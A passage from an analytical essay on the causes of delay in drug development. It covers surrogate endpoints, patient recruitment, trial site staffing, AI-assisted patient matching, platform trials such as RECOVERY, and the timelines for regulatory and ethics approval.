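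This does not prove that companies avoid long trials, since early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas for drugs. The researchers therefore compared solid tumours with blood cancers, where doctors can count cancer cells within weeks and the FDA accepts such counts as surrogates. Companies relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours. If long trials were the problem, blood cancers with good survival should not lack trials, and they didn't. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than solid tumours. (Asimov Press describes this as 112% more private investment, but the figure counts trials from all sponsors.) The researchers derived the 7% to 23% estimate from the same comparison and from how much longer a trial takes when patients live longer.

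The main objection is that blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. For instance, they may be easier to treat because drugs reach cells in the blood easily. The researchers reply that such an advantage should also produce more trials for the deadliest blood cancers, where trials are short with or without a surrogate. They found no clear difference between the deadliest blood cancers and the deadliest solid tumours. That answers the objection only if the advantage is the same for fast and slow cancers. Many patients with slow blood cancers, which surgeons cannot cut out, need one drug after another for years. Patients with a solid tumour that has not spread need fewer new drugs, because surgery can often cure them. That difference alone could produce more trials for slow blood cancers, even if companies did not care how long trials took.

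Williams (2019) also notes in *What inventions are we missing?* that preferring quick projects is not necessarily a mistake, since society benefits from quick results too. The three researchers therefore compared sponsors. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. Among trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor, nearly all were publicly funded. Companies seem to avoid long trials more than public funders do, though sponsor information was missing for about half of the trials.

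The paper estimates that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. This figure assumes that solid tumours would have improved as much as blood cancers if their trials had been equally short, so its reliability depends on how comparable the two are. More trials also do not necessarily provide better evidence. According to *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers*, only 12% of randomised trials in blood cancers have survival as their main endpoint, compared with 35% in solid tumours.

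### Data in which the time has already passed

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by using samples and records from people whom others have already followed for years. UK Biobank collected blood from 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has tracked their health since. A scientist who invents a blood test today can try it on samples from 2008 and see at once whether it predicts who fell ill over the next 18 years. Such data can show that a marker predicts disease, but not that a drug which changes the marker will prevent the disease. Extra heartbeats predicted death after a heart attack, for example, but the drugs that suppressed them in CAST increased deaths.

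Old randomised trials are more informative, because treatment was assigned at random. Spratt and colleagues (2023) trained an AI model on biopsy images from past prostate cancer trials to identify which patients benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They tested it on 1,594 men from a different trial, with a median follow-up of about 15 years. Hormone therapy reduced the rate at which the cancer spread by about two-thirds in the third of men the model picked out, and made little difference in the others. The model found a pattern that pathologists had not, and the team could check it without a new 15-year trial because the biopsies had been kept.

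Inheritance provides another kind of experiment, because a child randomly gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene, much as patients in a trial are randomly assigned to a treatment. In this method, called Mendelian randomisation, if a variant lowers LDL from birth and its carriers have fewer heart attacks, LDL probably helps cause them. In one American study, Black participants with a disabled copy of the gene *PCSK9* had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years. Drugs that block the protein this gene encodes now prevent heart attacks. The method gave the opposite result for HDL. If HDL were protective, people with one variant that raises it should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had as many as everyone else.

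Genetic evidence can help a company choose a drug target, but it cannot show how much a drug will help someone who starts taking it at 60, because a gene acts for a lifetime. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched more than 29,000 pairs of drug target and disease with known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as supported if the gene for the target also affected the disease or something very similar. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from Phase I to the market. The advantage was greatest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works.

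If an unsupported programme has a 10% chance of approval, a supported one would have about 26%, and a company would need an average of about four attempts to get one approval instead of ten. When the attempts have to follow one another, that could save decades, far more than shortening a single trial could.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. *ct-validation* describes a repeat of the analysis, which gave 2.63 with the original data, 1.60 with a combined set of open trial records and 2.92 with a single open database. Most of the genetic evidence was also found after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore considers it unclear how much companies would gain by using genetics to choose targets from the start. Minikel and colleagues report that when companies have done so, the first trial has come an average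 of 13 years after the genetic discovery. Most genetic links do not lead to a drug. For example, of 645 genes that recent studies newly linked to type 2 diabetes, two are targets of drugs on the market.

### Ageing

Researchers who want to slow ageing especially need surrogate endpoints, because a trial that measured human lifespan could take decades. Even the proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, which would count new diseases and deaths, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years.

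The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks. Cells carry chemical tags called methyl groups on their DNA, and the pattern of these tags changes with age. In 2013 Steve Horvath used machine learning to build a formula that estimates a person's age from the tags at 353 DNA sites, typically to within about four years. But a clock that gave everyone's exact age would be useless as a surrogate, because it could not distinguish a healthy 60-year-old from a frail one. Researchers later addressed this by training GrimAge on data about when people died, and DunedinPACE on how quickly about 1,000 New Zealanders of the same age declined over two decades.

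Evidence supports these clocks. People whose GrimAge is high for their age die sooner on average. Mouse clocks run more slowly in animals given rapamycin or fewer calories, both of which lengthen the lives of mice. In the CALERIE trial, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or cut their calories by an average of about 12% for two years. DunedinPACE slowed by 2% to 3% in the group that ate less.

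In the same trial, however, GrimAge did not change significantly, and nobody knows which clock was right. The participants were too young and too few for their death rates to show which. Clocks can also respond to things other than ageing, such as a shift in the mix of immune cells in the blood. They are also prone to measurement error. Higgins-Chen and colleagues (2022) found that several popular clocks gave ages up to nine years apart in repeat tests of the same blood sample, and showed how to reduce the error to a year or two.

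AI can further improve aging clocks by finding subtler patterns in more kinds of data. But a model trained on who died first can predict only which people are at risk. To predict whether a drug that lowers their scores also lengthens their lives, it must be trained on trials that recorded both scores and survival.

Some of those trials may already exist. Statins and blood pressure drugs reduce deaths, and researchers could measure the clocks in any blood that the old trials kept. A clock that passed that test could detect protection against heart disease, but it might not detect the effect of a drug that acts on ageing itself. To check that, researchers need several treatments that slow ageing in people, and they have not yet confirmed one. Even if five trials as long as TAME started tomorrow and all five drugs worked, researchers would wait more than six years for the first five points on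 the graph.

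## The supply of patients, trial sites and staff

A good surrogate shortens the time researchers must follow each patient, but they still have to find the patients. How long that takes depends on three numbers:

enrolment duration = patients needed ÷ (sites × patients per site per month)

A trial that needs 1,000 patients and has ten sites, each recruiting two a month, takes 50 months to fill. With 50 sites it takes ten months. In theory, a sponsor with enough money can fill a trial as fast as it likes by adding sites.

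Real trials are much slower than that. The typical enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Aitken shows that between 2013 and 2023 the number of participants in a trial rose by 32% while the number of sites fell by 9%. Each site therefore had to find 1.45 times as many patients (1.32 ÷ 0.91), which takes 45% longer at the same pace.

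### Why 50 sites are not five times as fast as ten

Most trial sites recruit fewer than two patients a month. Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 388 publicly funded trials, nearly all in the UK, and found a median of 0.95 recruits per site per month. This is probably a little too low, because the calculation usually treats every site as open for the whole recruitment period, although sites open one by one as each hospital finishes its contracts and approvals.

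The table shows what happens to the 1,000-patient trial if five sites open each month instead of all of them on the first day.

| Sites | Opening | Patients per site per month | Time to enrol 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All at once | 2 | 10 months |
| 50 | Five a month | 2 | 14.5 months |
| 100 | Five a month | 2 | 13.6 months |
| 50 | Five a month | 1 | 24.5 months |
| 50, of which five recruit nobody | Five a month | 1 | 26.7 months |

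Doubling the number of sites from 50 to 100 saves less than a month, because the trial is full before most of the extra sites have opened. A sponsor in this position would gain more by opening sites faster.

*Recruitment patterns in a large international randomized controlled trial of perioperative care* describes a trial that recruited 602 cancer patients at 48 sites in 12 countries. Recruiting the first half of the patients took 58 months, and recruiting the second half took only 24. The busiest fifth of the sites recruited almost 60% of the patients. Sites that took more than a year to recruit their first patient stayed slow afterwards, so a sponsor can identify many of the weak sites early.

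In Phase II and III trials, 11% of the sites that were ready to start enrolled nobody, according to Getz's *Enrollment Performance* (2012), which analysed nearly 16,000 sites. Including those that enrolled too few patients, 48% of all sites missed their targets. The share recruiting nobody does not seem to have fallen since then. It was about 14% in late-stage trials according to *Drug Developers Are Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* (2020), a summary from Tufts CSDD, a drug development research centre at Tufts University. Another one in ten of the sites that sponsors choose never opens, according to Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018).

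Sponsors now meet their own recruitment schedules more often. CenterWatch's *Recruitment Rates Rising, but Retention Rates Fall, According to New Study* reports that 77% of trials recruited on time or early, compared with 47% in 2012. Mary Jo Lamberti, who led the study, told CenterWatch that sponsors might have become better at recruiting or might be setting easier targets. Easier targets probably explain a good part of the improvement, since enrolment still takes well over a year.

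Trials without drug company backing have more visible trouble recruiting. Of the publicly funded trials that Jacques and colleagues reviewed, 63% reached their final recruitment target, and about a third of those needed extra time. In one British trial comparing two ways of removing the womb, the organisers expected 2.5 recruits per site per month. *Lessons learnt from the multi-centre LAparoscopic Versus Abdominal hysterectomy (LAVA)* reports that the lead hospital exceeded this rate, but the other 12 averaged 0.54. Many women already preferred one operation and did not want a computer to choose for them.

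How many patients a site recruits each month depends on how many people with the disease it sees, how many of them doctors invite to join the trial, how many meet the eligibility criteria, how many agree, and whether staff have time to enrol them. More money or better software can improve some of these factors much more than others.

### A disease with too few patients

Progeria is a genetic disease that makes children appear to age rapidly and usually kills them in their teens. Only about 400 children in the world are thought to have it, so opening more hospitals would not provide more patients for trials. When doctors in Boston began testing a drug called lonafarnib in 2007, 28 children from 16 countries took part, roughly three-quarters of all cases known at the time.

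Because there were so few patients, the researchers gave every child the drug and compared them with similar children who had never taken it. In an analysis published in 2018, one of 27 treated children had died after about two years, compared with nine of 27 untreated children. The hazard ratio was about 0.12, and by the event formula a trial needs only about nine deaths to detect an effect that strong. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because families who could travel to Boston may have differed in other ways. The FDA approved the drug in 2020.

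A trial of a progeria drug that prevented a quarter of deaths would need to record 508 deaths to show the effect, which is more than the number of children with the disease. Money can pay for flights and for genetic tests that find undiagnosed children, and software can search medical records for likely cases. Beyond that, researchers need drugs with larger effects, better surrogate endpoints or more information from each child.

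### Patients whom nobody asks

Alzheimer's disease has far more patients than its trials need. *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch* reports that the 164 drug trials under way in January 2024 needed 51,398 participants in total. About 7.2 million Americans have the disease, so 0.7% of them could fill every trial. *Rethinking Alzheimer's Disease Therapy* counts 182 trials in January 2025, an increase too small to change that share much.

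Few of these patients reach a trial, because doctors seldom refer them and many cannot get the necessary diagnostic tests, as *Translating evidence into practice* points out. Trials also need particular kinds of patient. The A4 study tested a drug in people who had amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, but no symptoms yet. Finding 1,169 participants took more than three years, during which researchers screened 6,763 volunteers and gave almost 4,500 of them expensive brain scans.

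A blood test can now do much of that sorting. Eli Lilly used one to select participants for a later trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which enrolled 2,196 people. Some joined at 32 community sites run by the company Care Access. Its paper, *Decentralized community-integrated research sites drive higher randomization rates*, reports higher recruitment at those sites than at the other 196. The company relied on its own records and had only an average for the other sites, so the gap may partly reflect the sites' locations.

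The best figures on participation come from cancer. *National Estimates of the Participation of Patients With Cancer in Clinical Research* (Unger et al., 2024) used records from 1,200 US cancer programmes for 2013 to 2017 and estimated that 7.1% of patients joined a treatment trial. The share was 21.6% at comprehensive cancer centres designated by the National Cancer Institute and 4.1% at community programmes. Unger says in Fred Hutch's *One in five people with cancer participate in medical research studies* (2024) that most patients will join a trial if they get the chance. In the British data, 72% of eligible people agreed to take part in the median trial, which supports his view.

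If every hospital enrolled patients at the same rate as the comprehensive centres, treatment trials would have three times as many participants. That is an upper limit, because some patients go to those centres specifically to join a trial.

Many patients screened for trials do not qualify. In *Audit of screen failure in 15 randomised studies*, doctors could not enrol 51% of the 7,481 patients they screened. More than half of these did not meet the entry criteria, and 22% declined the treatment. *Control, Fludrocortisone or Midodrine for the treatment of Orthostatic Hypotension (CONFORM-OH)* describes a British trial of drugs for a form of low blood pressure that enrolled a smaller share. Staff screened 282 patients, found 49 eligible and enrolled 13. Five of the nine sites recruited nobody, and the organisers stopped the trial after nine months.

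Sponsors set these criteria, so they can relax them. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) used AI and the records of about 61,000 patients to simulate lung cancer trials with different criteria. Dropping the criteria that made little difference more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average, without reducing the estimated benefit of the drugs. However, those results come from past records, and some criteria protect people for whom a drug would be dangerous.

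### Too many trials for the same patients

Cancer immunotherapy shows how trials can slow one another down. Around 2014 regulators began approving drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that help tumours hold back immune cells. Companies rushed to test similar drugs and combinations. The Cancer Research Institute, an American charity, counted 1,502 trials of such drugs in 2017 and 5,683 at the end of 2021.

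Suppose a hospital sees two patients a month who qualify for a trial and are willing to join. If five trials there want the same kind of patient, each gets an average of 0.4 a month. A trial that needs 1,000 patients and has 50 such hospitals will take 50 months to fill, the same time it would take with ten hospitals that had no competing trials. Starting a sixth trial would slow the other five, because the number of available patients would stay the same.

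Companies completed more trials in non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, than in any other disease in 2025, with a total of 254, according to Muscara and Noll (2026) in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*. Many of the newer drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation, so recruiting patients with a common cancer poses much the same problem as recruiting for a rare disease. For example, about 1% to 2% of non-small-cell lung cancers have a change called a RET fusion, so a sponsor that wants 100 such patients has to test between 5,000 and 10,000.

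The trials are also concentrated in places with relatively few of the patients. *The Distribution of NSCLC Early Phase Clinical Trial Sites* (2026), by the American lung cancer charity LUNGevity, examined 555 company-run Phase I trials that opened between 2020 and 2024. The United States had 45% of the sites but has about a tenth of the world's new lung cancer cases, while China had 11% of the sites and has more than two-fifths of the cases. The analysis used an American registry that misses some Chinese trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. LUNGevity notes that a shortage of available sites has been pushing trials out of the United States.

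China has added a great deal of capacity. According to Aitken, companies based there started 3% of the world's industry trials in 2013, 14% in 2018 and 28% in 2023. Their trial starts rose from about 650 in 2018 to 1,360 in 2023. The world total rose by about 200 over the same period, so companies elsewhere started roughly 500 fewer trials in 2023 than in 2018. IQVIA reports that China now leads in Phase I trials, while the United States still leads in Phases II and III. China's growth may be levelling off, since the IQVIA Institute reports that Chinese companies started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024.

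Most of China's growth has come from trials that recruit only in China, which American regulators do not always accept as sufficient. In 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for another trial of sintilimab, a PD-1 drug whose main lung cancer trial had included only Chinese patients. A company can therefore quickly test in Chinese hospitals whether a drug looks promising, but may still need patients from elsewhere before it can sell the drug in the United States.

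### The people who run trials

Each trial site needs someone, usually a research coordinator, to find patients, explain the trial to them, arrange their visits and record the results. A site without enough coordinators may recruit nobody even when it has many suitable patients.

*Factors Associated With the Acceleration of Patient Enrollment in Clinical Studies* compared 106 centres, 34 of which had enrolled nobody. Coordinators were active at 41.7% of the centres that enrolled patients and at 11.8% of those that didn't. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to employ coordinators, so this does not prove that coordinators cause the difference. *Same-Day Multidisciplinary Clinics for Patients With Newly Diagnosed Adult Solid Tumor Cancer*, a review of clinics where patients see several specialists in one day, found a similar pattern. A pancreatic cancer clinic with research staff on hand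 enrolled 33% of its patients in treatment trials at their first visit, while a bowel cancer clinic without dedicated coordinators enrolled 3.4%, about the same as ordinary care.

Hospitals find it hard to keep clinical research staff. People in the industry usually cite a 2022 letter by the Society for Clinical Research Sites, which said that annual staff turnover had risen from 10–37% before the pandemic to 35–61%. The society represents sites and wants sponsors to pay them more, and hospitals' own records show lower turnover. *Trends in turnover and turbulence at a large academic medical center* (Stroo, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that voluntary turnover at Duke University peaked at 19.1% in the year to June 2021 and had fallen to 15.5% three years later. At two institutions in Cincinnati, turnover in 2022 was 19% to 37.5%, depending on the job, according to *Development of an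 undergraduate certificate in clinical and translational science*.

Even the lower turnover rates are costly. Stroo and colleagues cite an estimate of $50,000 to $60,000 to replace one coordinator. About half of the people who leave Duke do so within two years of arriving. The shortage seems to be easing. In an annual survey cited by Stroo and colleagues, 63% of sites named staffing as a major challenge in 2023 and 36% did in 2024.

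Money can relieve this shortage, but the way sponsors pay for trials contributes to it. Holmes, Boynton and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing interactions between clinical trial sponsors and study research sites*, explain that the payments for one trial rarely cover the cost of the staff it needs. A hospital with only a few trials may have to let its coordinators go when one trial ends, and then has no experienced staff when the next begins. The group, which includes employees of the drug company Sanofi and the trial contractor ICON, recommends that sponsors commit to sites for several years.

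Software can make the work harder as well as easier. Each sponsor tends to bring its own systems, and Holmes and colleagues cite a finding that about 60% of sites use at least 20 of them every day. A new tool that saves coordinators time on each patient is of little use if they spend that time logging in to another system.

### What patient-matching software has achieved

Finding eligible patients largely involves reading medical records. A trial may have dozens of entry criteria, and the information needed to check them is often in doctors' free-text notes, which large language models can interpret but ordinary database searches cannot.

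Large language models have done well in tests of matching patients to trials. TrialGPT, described in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, starts from a patient and searches for suitable trials. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found more than 90% of the relevant trials while discarding over 94% of the collection. RECTIFIER starts from a trial and searches for patients. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that it judged 13 criteria for a heart failure trial with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, depending on the criterion, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff.

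If a tool is right 98% of the time on each of 13 criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets all 13 right for only 77% of patients (0.98¹³), so staff still have to check the results. These figures also don't show that trials fill sooner, because patients found by the software may never be called or may decline.

One randomised comparison, *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu et al., 2025), did measure enrolment. It assigned 4,476 possible candidates for the heart failure trial either to screening by RECTIFIER followed by staff review or to staff review alone. Staff using RECTIFIER confirmed 20.4% of patients as eligible and enrolled 35, compared with 12.7% and 19 for staff working without it.

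If every site had the same gain, enrolment would take a little over half as long. But the result comes from 54 enrolled patients in one American hospital system, and the true gain could be close to zero or as high as threefold. The software helped the same staff get through more records, so it should help most where suitable patients are plentiful and nobody has had time to look for them. It would help less in progeria, where doctors already know most of the patients, or in a cancer for which many trials are recruiting, where trials using the same software would find the same people.

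### More answers from the same patients

When patients are scarce, researchers can also try to learn more from each one, most simply by sharing a control group among several drugs. The HEALEY trial of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, began in 2020 and tested four drugs side by side. For each drug, about 120 patients took it and 40 took a placebo, and the researchers pooled the placebo patients. This took 640 patients in all, rather than the 960 needed for four separate trials with 120 people in each group. Patients also had a three-in-four chance of getting a drug instead of one in two, which makes a trial more attractive to join.

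All four drugs failed, but the researchers knew this in under three years and could use the same hospitals to test others. A trial like this, which adds and drops treatments as it runs, is called a platform trial. One drawback is that the drugs share a placebo group, so if those patients happen to do badly, every drug looks better than it is. Another is that companies have to let someone else test their product alongside a rival's. The organisers also have to decide which drugs to test on the available patients. *Repurposed drug prioritization pipeline for a multi‐arm platform trial* describes how researchers chose among existing drugs for a platform trial in Alzheimer's disease. AI could help with this choice, especially if it also supplies more candidate drugs than there are patients to test them.

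The most successful platform trial so far is RECOVERY, which tested treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19. Peter Horby, Martin Landray and their colleagues at Oxford drafted the plan on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. A computer assigned each patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs, and no placebo was used. Doctors filled in one short form at the start and another when the patient died, went home or had been in the trial for 28 days. The researchers got the rest of the data from national health records. The main question was whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

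By 8 June, 176 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients. That is about 24 per hospital per month, 25 times the median that Jacques and colleagues found. The first treatment to succeed was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Of 2,104 patients assigned to it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 who received usual care alone. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined. That month they also reported, using the same control group, that hydroxychloroquine and a combination of two HIV drugs did not reduce deaths.

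In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone reduced deaths by 17% after adjustment for age, an effect that only a very large trial could have shown. By the event formula, detecting a reduction of that size takes about 1,360 deaths when the control group has twice as many patients as the drug group, and RECOVERY recorded 1,592. The benefit depended on how ill patients were. Among those on ventilators, deaths fell from 41% to 29%, while those who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed.

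Few other researchers managed anything similar, even though there were patients all over the world. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA examined 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials and found that only 5% belonged to trials that were randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Hospitals enrolled patients in hundreds of small trials that could not give one, which left fewer patients for larger trials.

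RECOVERY had several advantages that most trials lack. Britain has one national health service, and its chief medical officers wrote to hospitals asking doctors to enrol patients. Regulators approved the trial within days. The government suspended most other medical research, which freed nurses for RECOVERY but delayed other studies. Dexamethasone had been in use for about 60 years, so the researchers already knew its side effects and could buy it easily. Above all, the disease was common, and a quarter of the patients in hospital died within a month.

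Some of the method works without a pandemic. In Denmark, researchers used the government's electronic mail system to invite older people to a trial of a high-dose flu vaccine and followed them through national hospital records. They enrolled more than 332,000 people over three winters. The high-dose vaccine did not clearly reduce hospital admissions for flu or pneumonia, and a smaller trial would probably have left the question in doubt. Such a trial needs a treatment that doctors can give without much extra work and an outcome that hospitals already record, such as admission or death. Hospitals don't track the slow loss of memory in early Alzheimer's disease, so researchers still have to test each patient repeatedly in person.

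## Approvals, site start-up and gaps between trials

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. An ordinary trial usually takes most of a year to reach that point, much of it spent on permissions and contracts.

### From finished plan to first patient

After finishing the protocol (the trial's formal plan), a sponsor still needs permission from a regulator, approval from an ethics committee, a contract with each hospital and a supply of the drug.

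The regulator's review is often the shortest step in starting a trial. Before a first human trial in the United States, the sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, the manufacturing details and the protocol. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

Ethics committees check that a study treats its participants fairly and does not expose them to needless risk. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) says that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Both figures come from a single brain injury study, described in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020), in which committees for 66 hospitals in 18 countries received the same protocol.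 The median wait was 50 days where a local committee decided, 138 days where the protocol went first to a central one, and 114 days across all the hospitals.

These figures are a poor guide to drug trials, because the study observed patients without testing a treatment. The local figure also rests on only ten hospitals. Four of the seven countries with local review were Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Serbia, where committees approved the protocol without asking for changes, so the gap may reflect the countries more than the type of committee. The spread is more informative than the medians, with approval taking one day at hospitals in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one in Britain. The median was 98 days in countries where a central approval covered every hospital, and 189 days where each hospital's committee reviewed the whole protocol again after central approval. No committee rejected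 the study, although many asked for changes, often to the consent procedure or the information for patients.

Contracts with hospitals can take longer still. The sponsor and the hospital have to agree on a price for every scan and blood test, who pays if the drug injures a patient, and who may publish the results. The hospital's pharmacy and laboratories also have to confirm that they can do the work. In Tufts CSDD's 2018 survey, sites took an average of about 31 weeks to go from selection to readiness.

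The drug also has to be ready. For an antibody, manufacturers must grow the cells that produce it, purify a batch and test it, which commonly takes about a year from the finished design. They can go faster if they run the steps side by side and accept that some work may be wasted. In 2020, Eli Lilly and AbCellera gave a COVID-19 antibody to the first patient about three months after receiving the blood sample it came from.

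Sponsors usually work on these tasks at the same time, so the slowest one determines when the trial starts. If contracts take seven months and the FDA takes one of those months to answer, an instant answer would not start the trial any sooner.

### Do trials start sooner in Australia?

Australia lets most early trials go ahead once an ethics committee has approved them. The sponsor notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not review the science first. Asimov Press argues that the United States should adopt this system for most first human trials of small-molecule drugs. It reports, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, but direct measurements of the difference are hard to find. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*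 states that the path from early discovery to an IND is 50% to 70% faster in China and Australia. It gives no source, and most early trials in Australia don't need the equivalent of an IND.

The rules for a first human trial differ as follows:

| Country | Whose agreement the sponsor needs | Time limit for the regulator | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA and an ethics committee | 30 days | Pilot of earlier, piecemeal review, announced in 2026 |
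| Australia | Ethics committee, for most trials | None, since the sponsor only notifies it | Little change since the scheme began in 1991 |
| United Kingdom | Regulator and an ethics committee, through one application | 30 days for the first review | Single application since 2022, and new trial regulations in force since 28 April 2026 |
| China | Regulator and an ethics committee | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs | Silence has counted as consent since 2018. The 30-day route became national in September 2025 |

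The FDA's 30 days alone cannot explain a twofold difference, particularly when an ethics committee is reviewing the protocol during the same month. Preparing the application takes much longer. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, sponsors take more than a year on average to get from their first formal meeting with the FDA about an IND to submitting it. They spend part of that time on animal studies and manufacturing, which they would also need in Australia. A lighter system could shorten the rest, because sponsors would have fewer documents to write and fewer questions to anticipate.

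Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials arise at trial sites, such as hospitals, and not at the FDA. She now works for a company that runs trials, so she has an interest in the question, but she no longer has to defend the agency. She named Spain, Australia and China as places where early trials start sooner and cost less than in the United States. Spain's regulator must authorise a trial before it begins, so a country can apparently start trials quickly without giving up prior review.

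Britain's experience supports her point. In April 2025 the government set a target of cutting the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026. The regulator's first review accounts for only 30 of those days, so the government could not have met its target by speeding up the regulator alone.

The US government has started with the application. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) published the final design of a pilot in which universities, hospitals and other research institutions help sponsors prepare their INDs. The FDA will review each part as it arrives, before the formal 30-day review begins. It expects to select eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions. The standards stay the same (National Law Review, *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*), and the agency can still stop a trial from starting.

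Officials hope that reforming the earliest stage will take 6 to 12 months off a drug's development, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*. Reducing the number of clinical holds, which are orders not to begin a trial, would contribute little to that. About 9% of new INDs received a hold in the FDA's 2013 financial year. If each hold delays a trial by three months, preventing every hold would save an average of eight days per application. Most of the saving would have to come from faster preparation and from hospitals being ready to start once the FDA allows the trial to begin.

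### Why programmes stop between trials

After a trial ends, there is often a gap before the drug's next trial starts. Roland found that these gaps totalled 17 months in a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. According to the IQVIA Institute, they lengthened by three months in 2025. That would bring the total to about 20 months, though this is approximate because IQVIA has revised some of its other figures for 2024.

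A much larger estimate comes from Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, who said in Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data* that 45% of the time between the start of Phase I and the application for approval is "dead time", in which staff do paperwork. The IQVIA Institute gave the same share for gaps in 2024. Roland's 17 months is less than a fifth of the time from Phase I to application, so the 45% must include delays that his figure leaves out. "Paperwork" is also a poor description of what happens in the gaps.

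After Phase II, a company may wait up to 70 days to meet with the FDA about the results. A small company often has to raise the money for Phase III before it can order the drug supply or approach hospitals.

Sponsors could prepare for Phase III while Phase II is still running, but most drugs fail in Phase II. Suppose preparation takes a year and costs $10 million. If the company waits for the result, it pays $10 million for each drug that goes on to Phase III. If it always prepares in advance, it also pays for the drugs that fail. At the 39% success rate that Aitken gives for Phase II, the cost per drug that goes on is:

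$10 million ÷ 0.39 ≈ $26 million

The company pays an extra $16 million to save a year. That is a bargain for a drug with billions in expected sales, but a company with $20 million in the bank can't afford it. If the success rate were 60%, the extra cost would fall to about $7 million. Better drugs could therefore shorten programmes even if each trial took just as long, because companies would have less reason to wait for one result before preparing the next trial.

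The FDA wants to shorten the gaps between trials by seeing results earlier. In April 2026 it announced two "real-time" cancer trials, one run by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, in which the agency receives agreed safety and efficacy signals as they occur (FDA, 2026). Normally the sponsor collects and analyses the data first. The agency hopes that trials will eventually move from one phase to the next with little or no pause.

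So far these trials have shown only that the data can reach the FDA. The agency had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial by the time of the announcement, while Amgen was still choosing its sites. Neither trial had yet shown that a drug reached its next phase sooner. The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims and set specific measures of success. Earlier data would help a sponsor that is waiting for the FDA's opinion much more than one that is waiting for investors.

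### The final review

The FDA's ten-month clock for standard review of a new drug starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a company waits about 12 months in all. With priority review, it waits about eight months.

In June 2025 the agency announced a voucher scheme that aims for a decision in one to two months. It gives vouchers to companies whose products serve national priorities, such as making essential medicines in the United States. A company with a voucher must submit its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so some of the review happens earlier. The scheme could still save most of a year for a drug that would otherwise have a standard review, which is less than a tenth of a ten-year programme.

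The early results were mixed. The first approval, in December 2025, took about two months, but it was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic doctors had known for more than 20 years. Bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, was a harder case. The FDA missed the two-month target and turned the drug down in February 2026, more than four months after the company applied. The drug clearly lowered the chemical that causes the pain, but the agency did not lower its standard of proof to meet the target. It was not convinced that the reduction let patients spend more time in the sun, and wanted results from a further trial.

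### Which of these delays AI can shorten

AI can already help to write an application, check it for contradictions and draft answers to a committee's questions. It could also translate documents, and those from the brain injury study's ethics reviews were in 15 languages. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked biomedical researchers whether advanced AI could make ethics approval about 100 times faster, and four of the seven who answered found that plausible. That speedup would cut the median of 114 days in Timmers and colleagues to a little over a day. A committee that meets once a month cannot approve applications that fast, however quickly its members read them.

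The same problem arises with contracts. Suppose a contract passes between a sponsor and a hospital five times, and each time it waits ten days in someone's inbox before a lawyer spends two hours on it. The negotiation takes 50 days but only ten hours of work. Software that helps the lawyers read faster would save some of those ten hours. To avoid the wait, both organisations would have to let software settle routine points the same day or agree to use a standard contract, which doesn't require AI.

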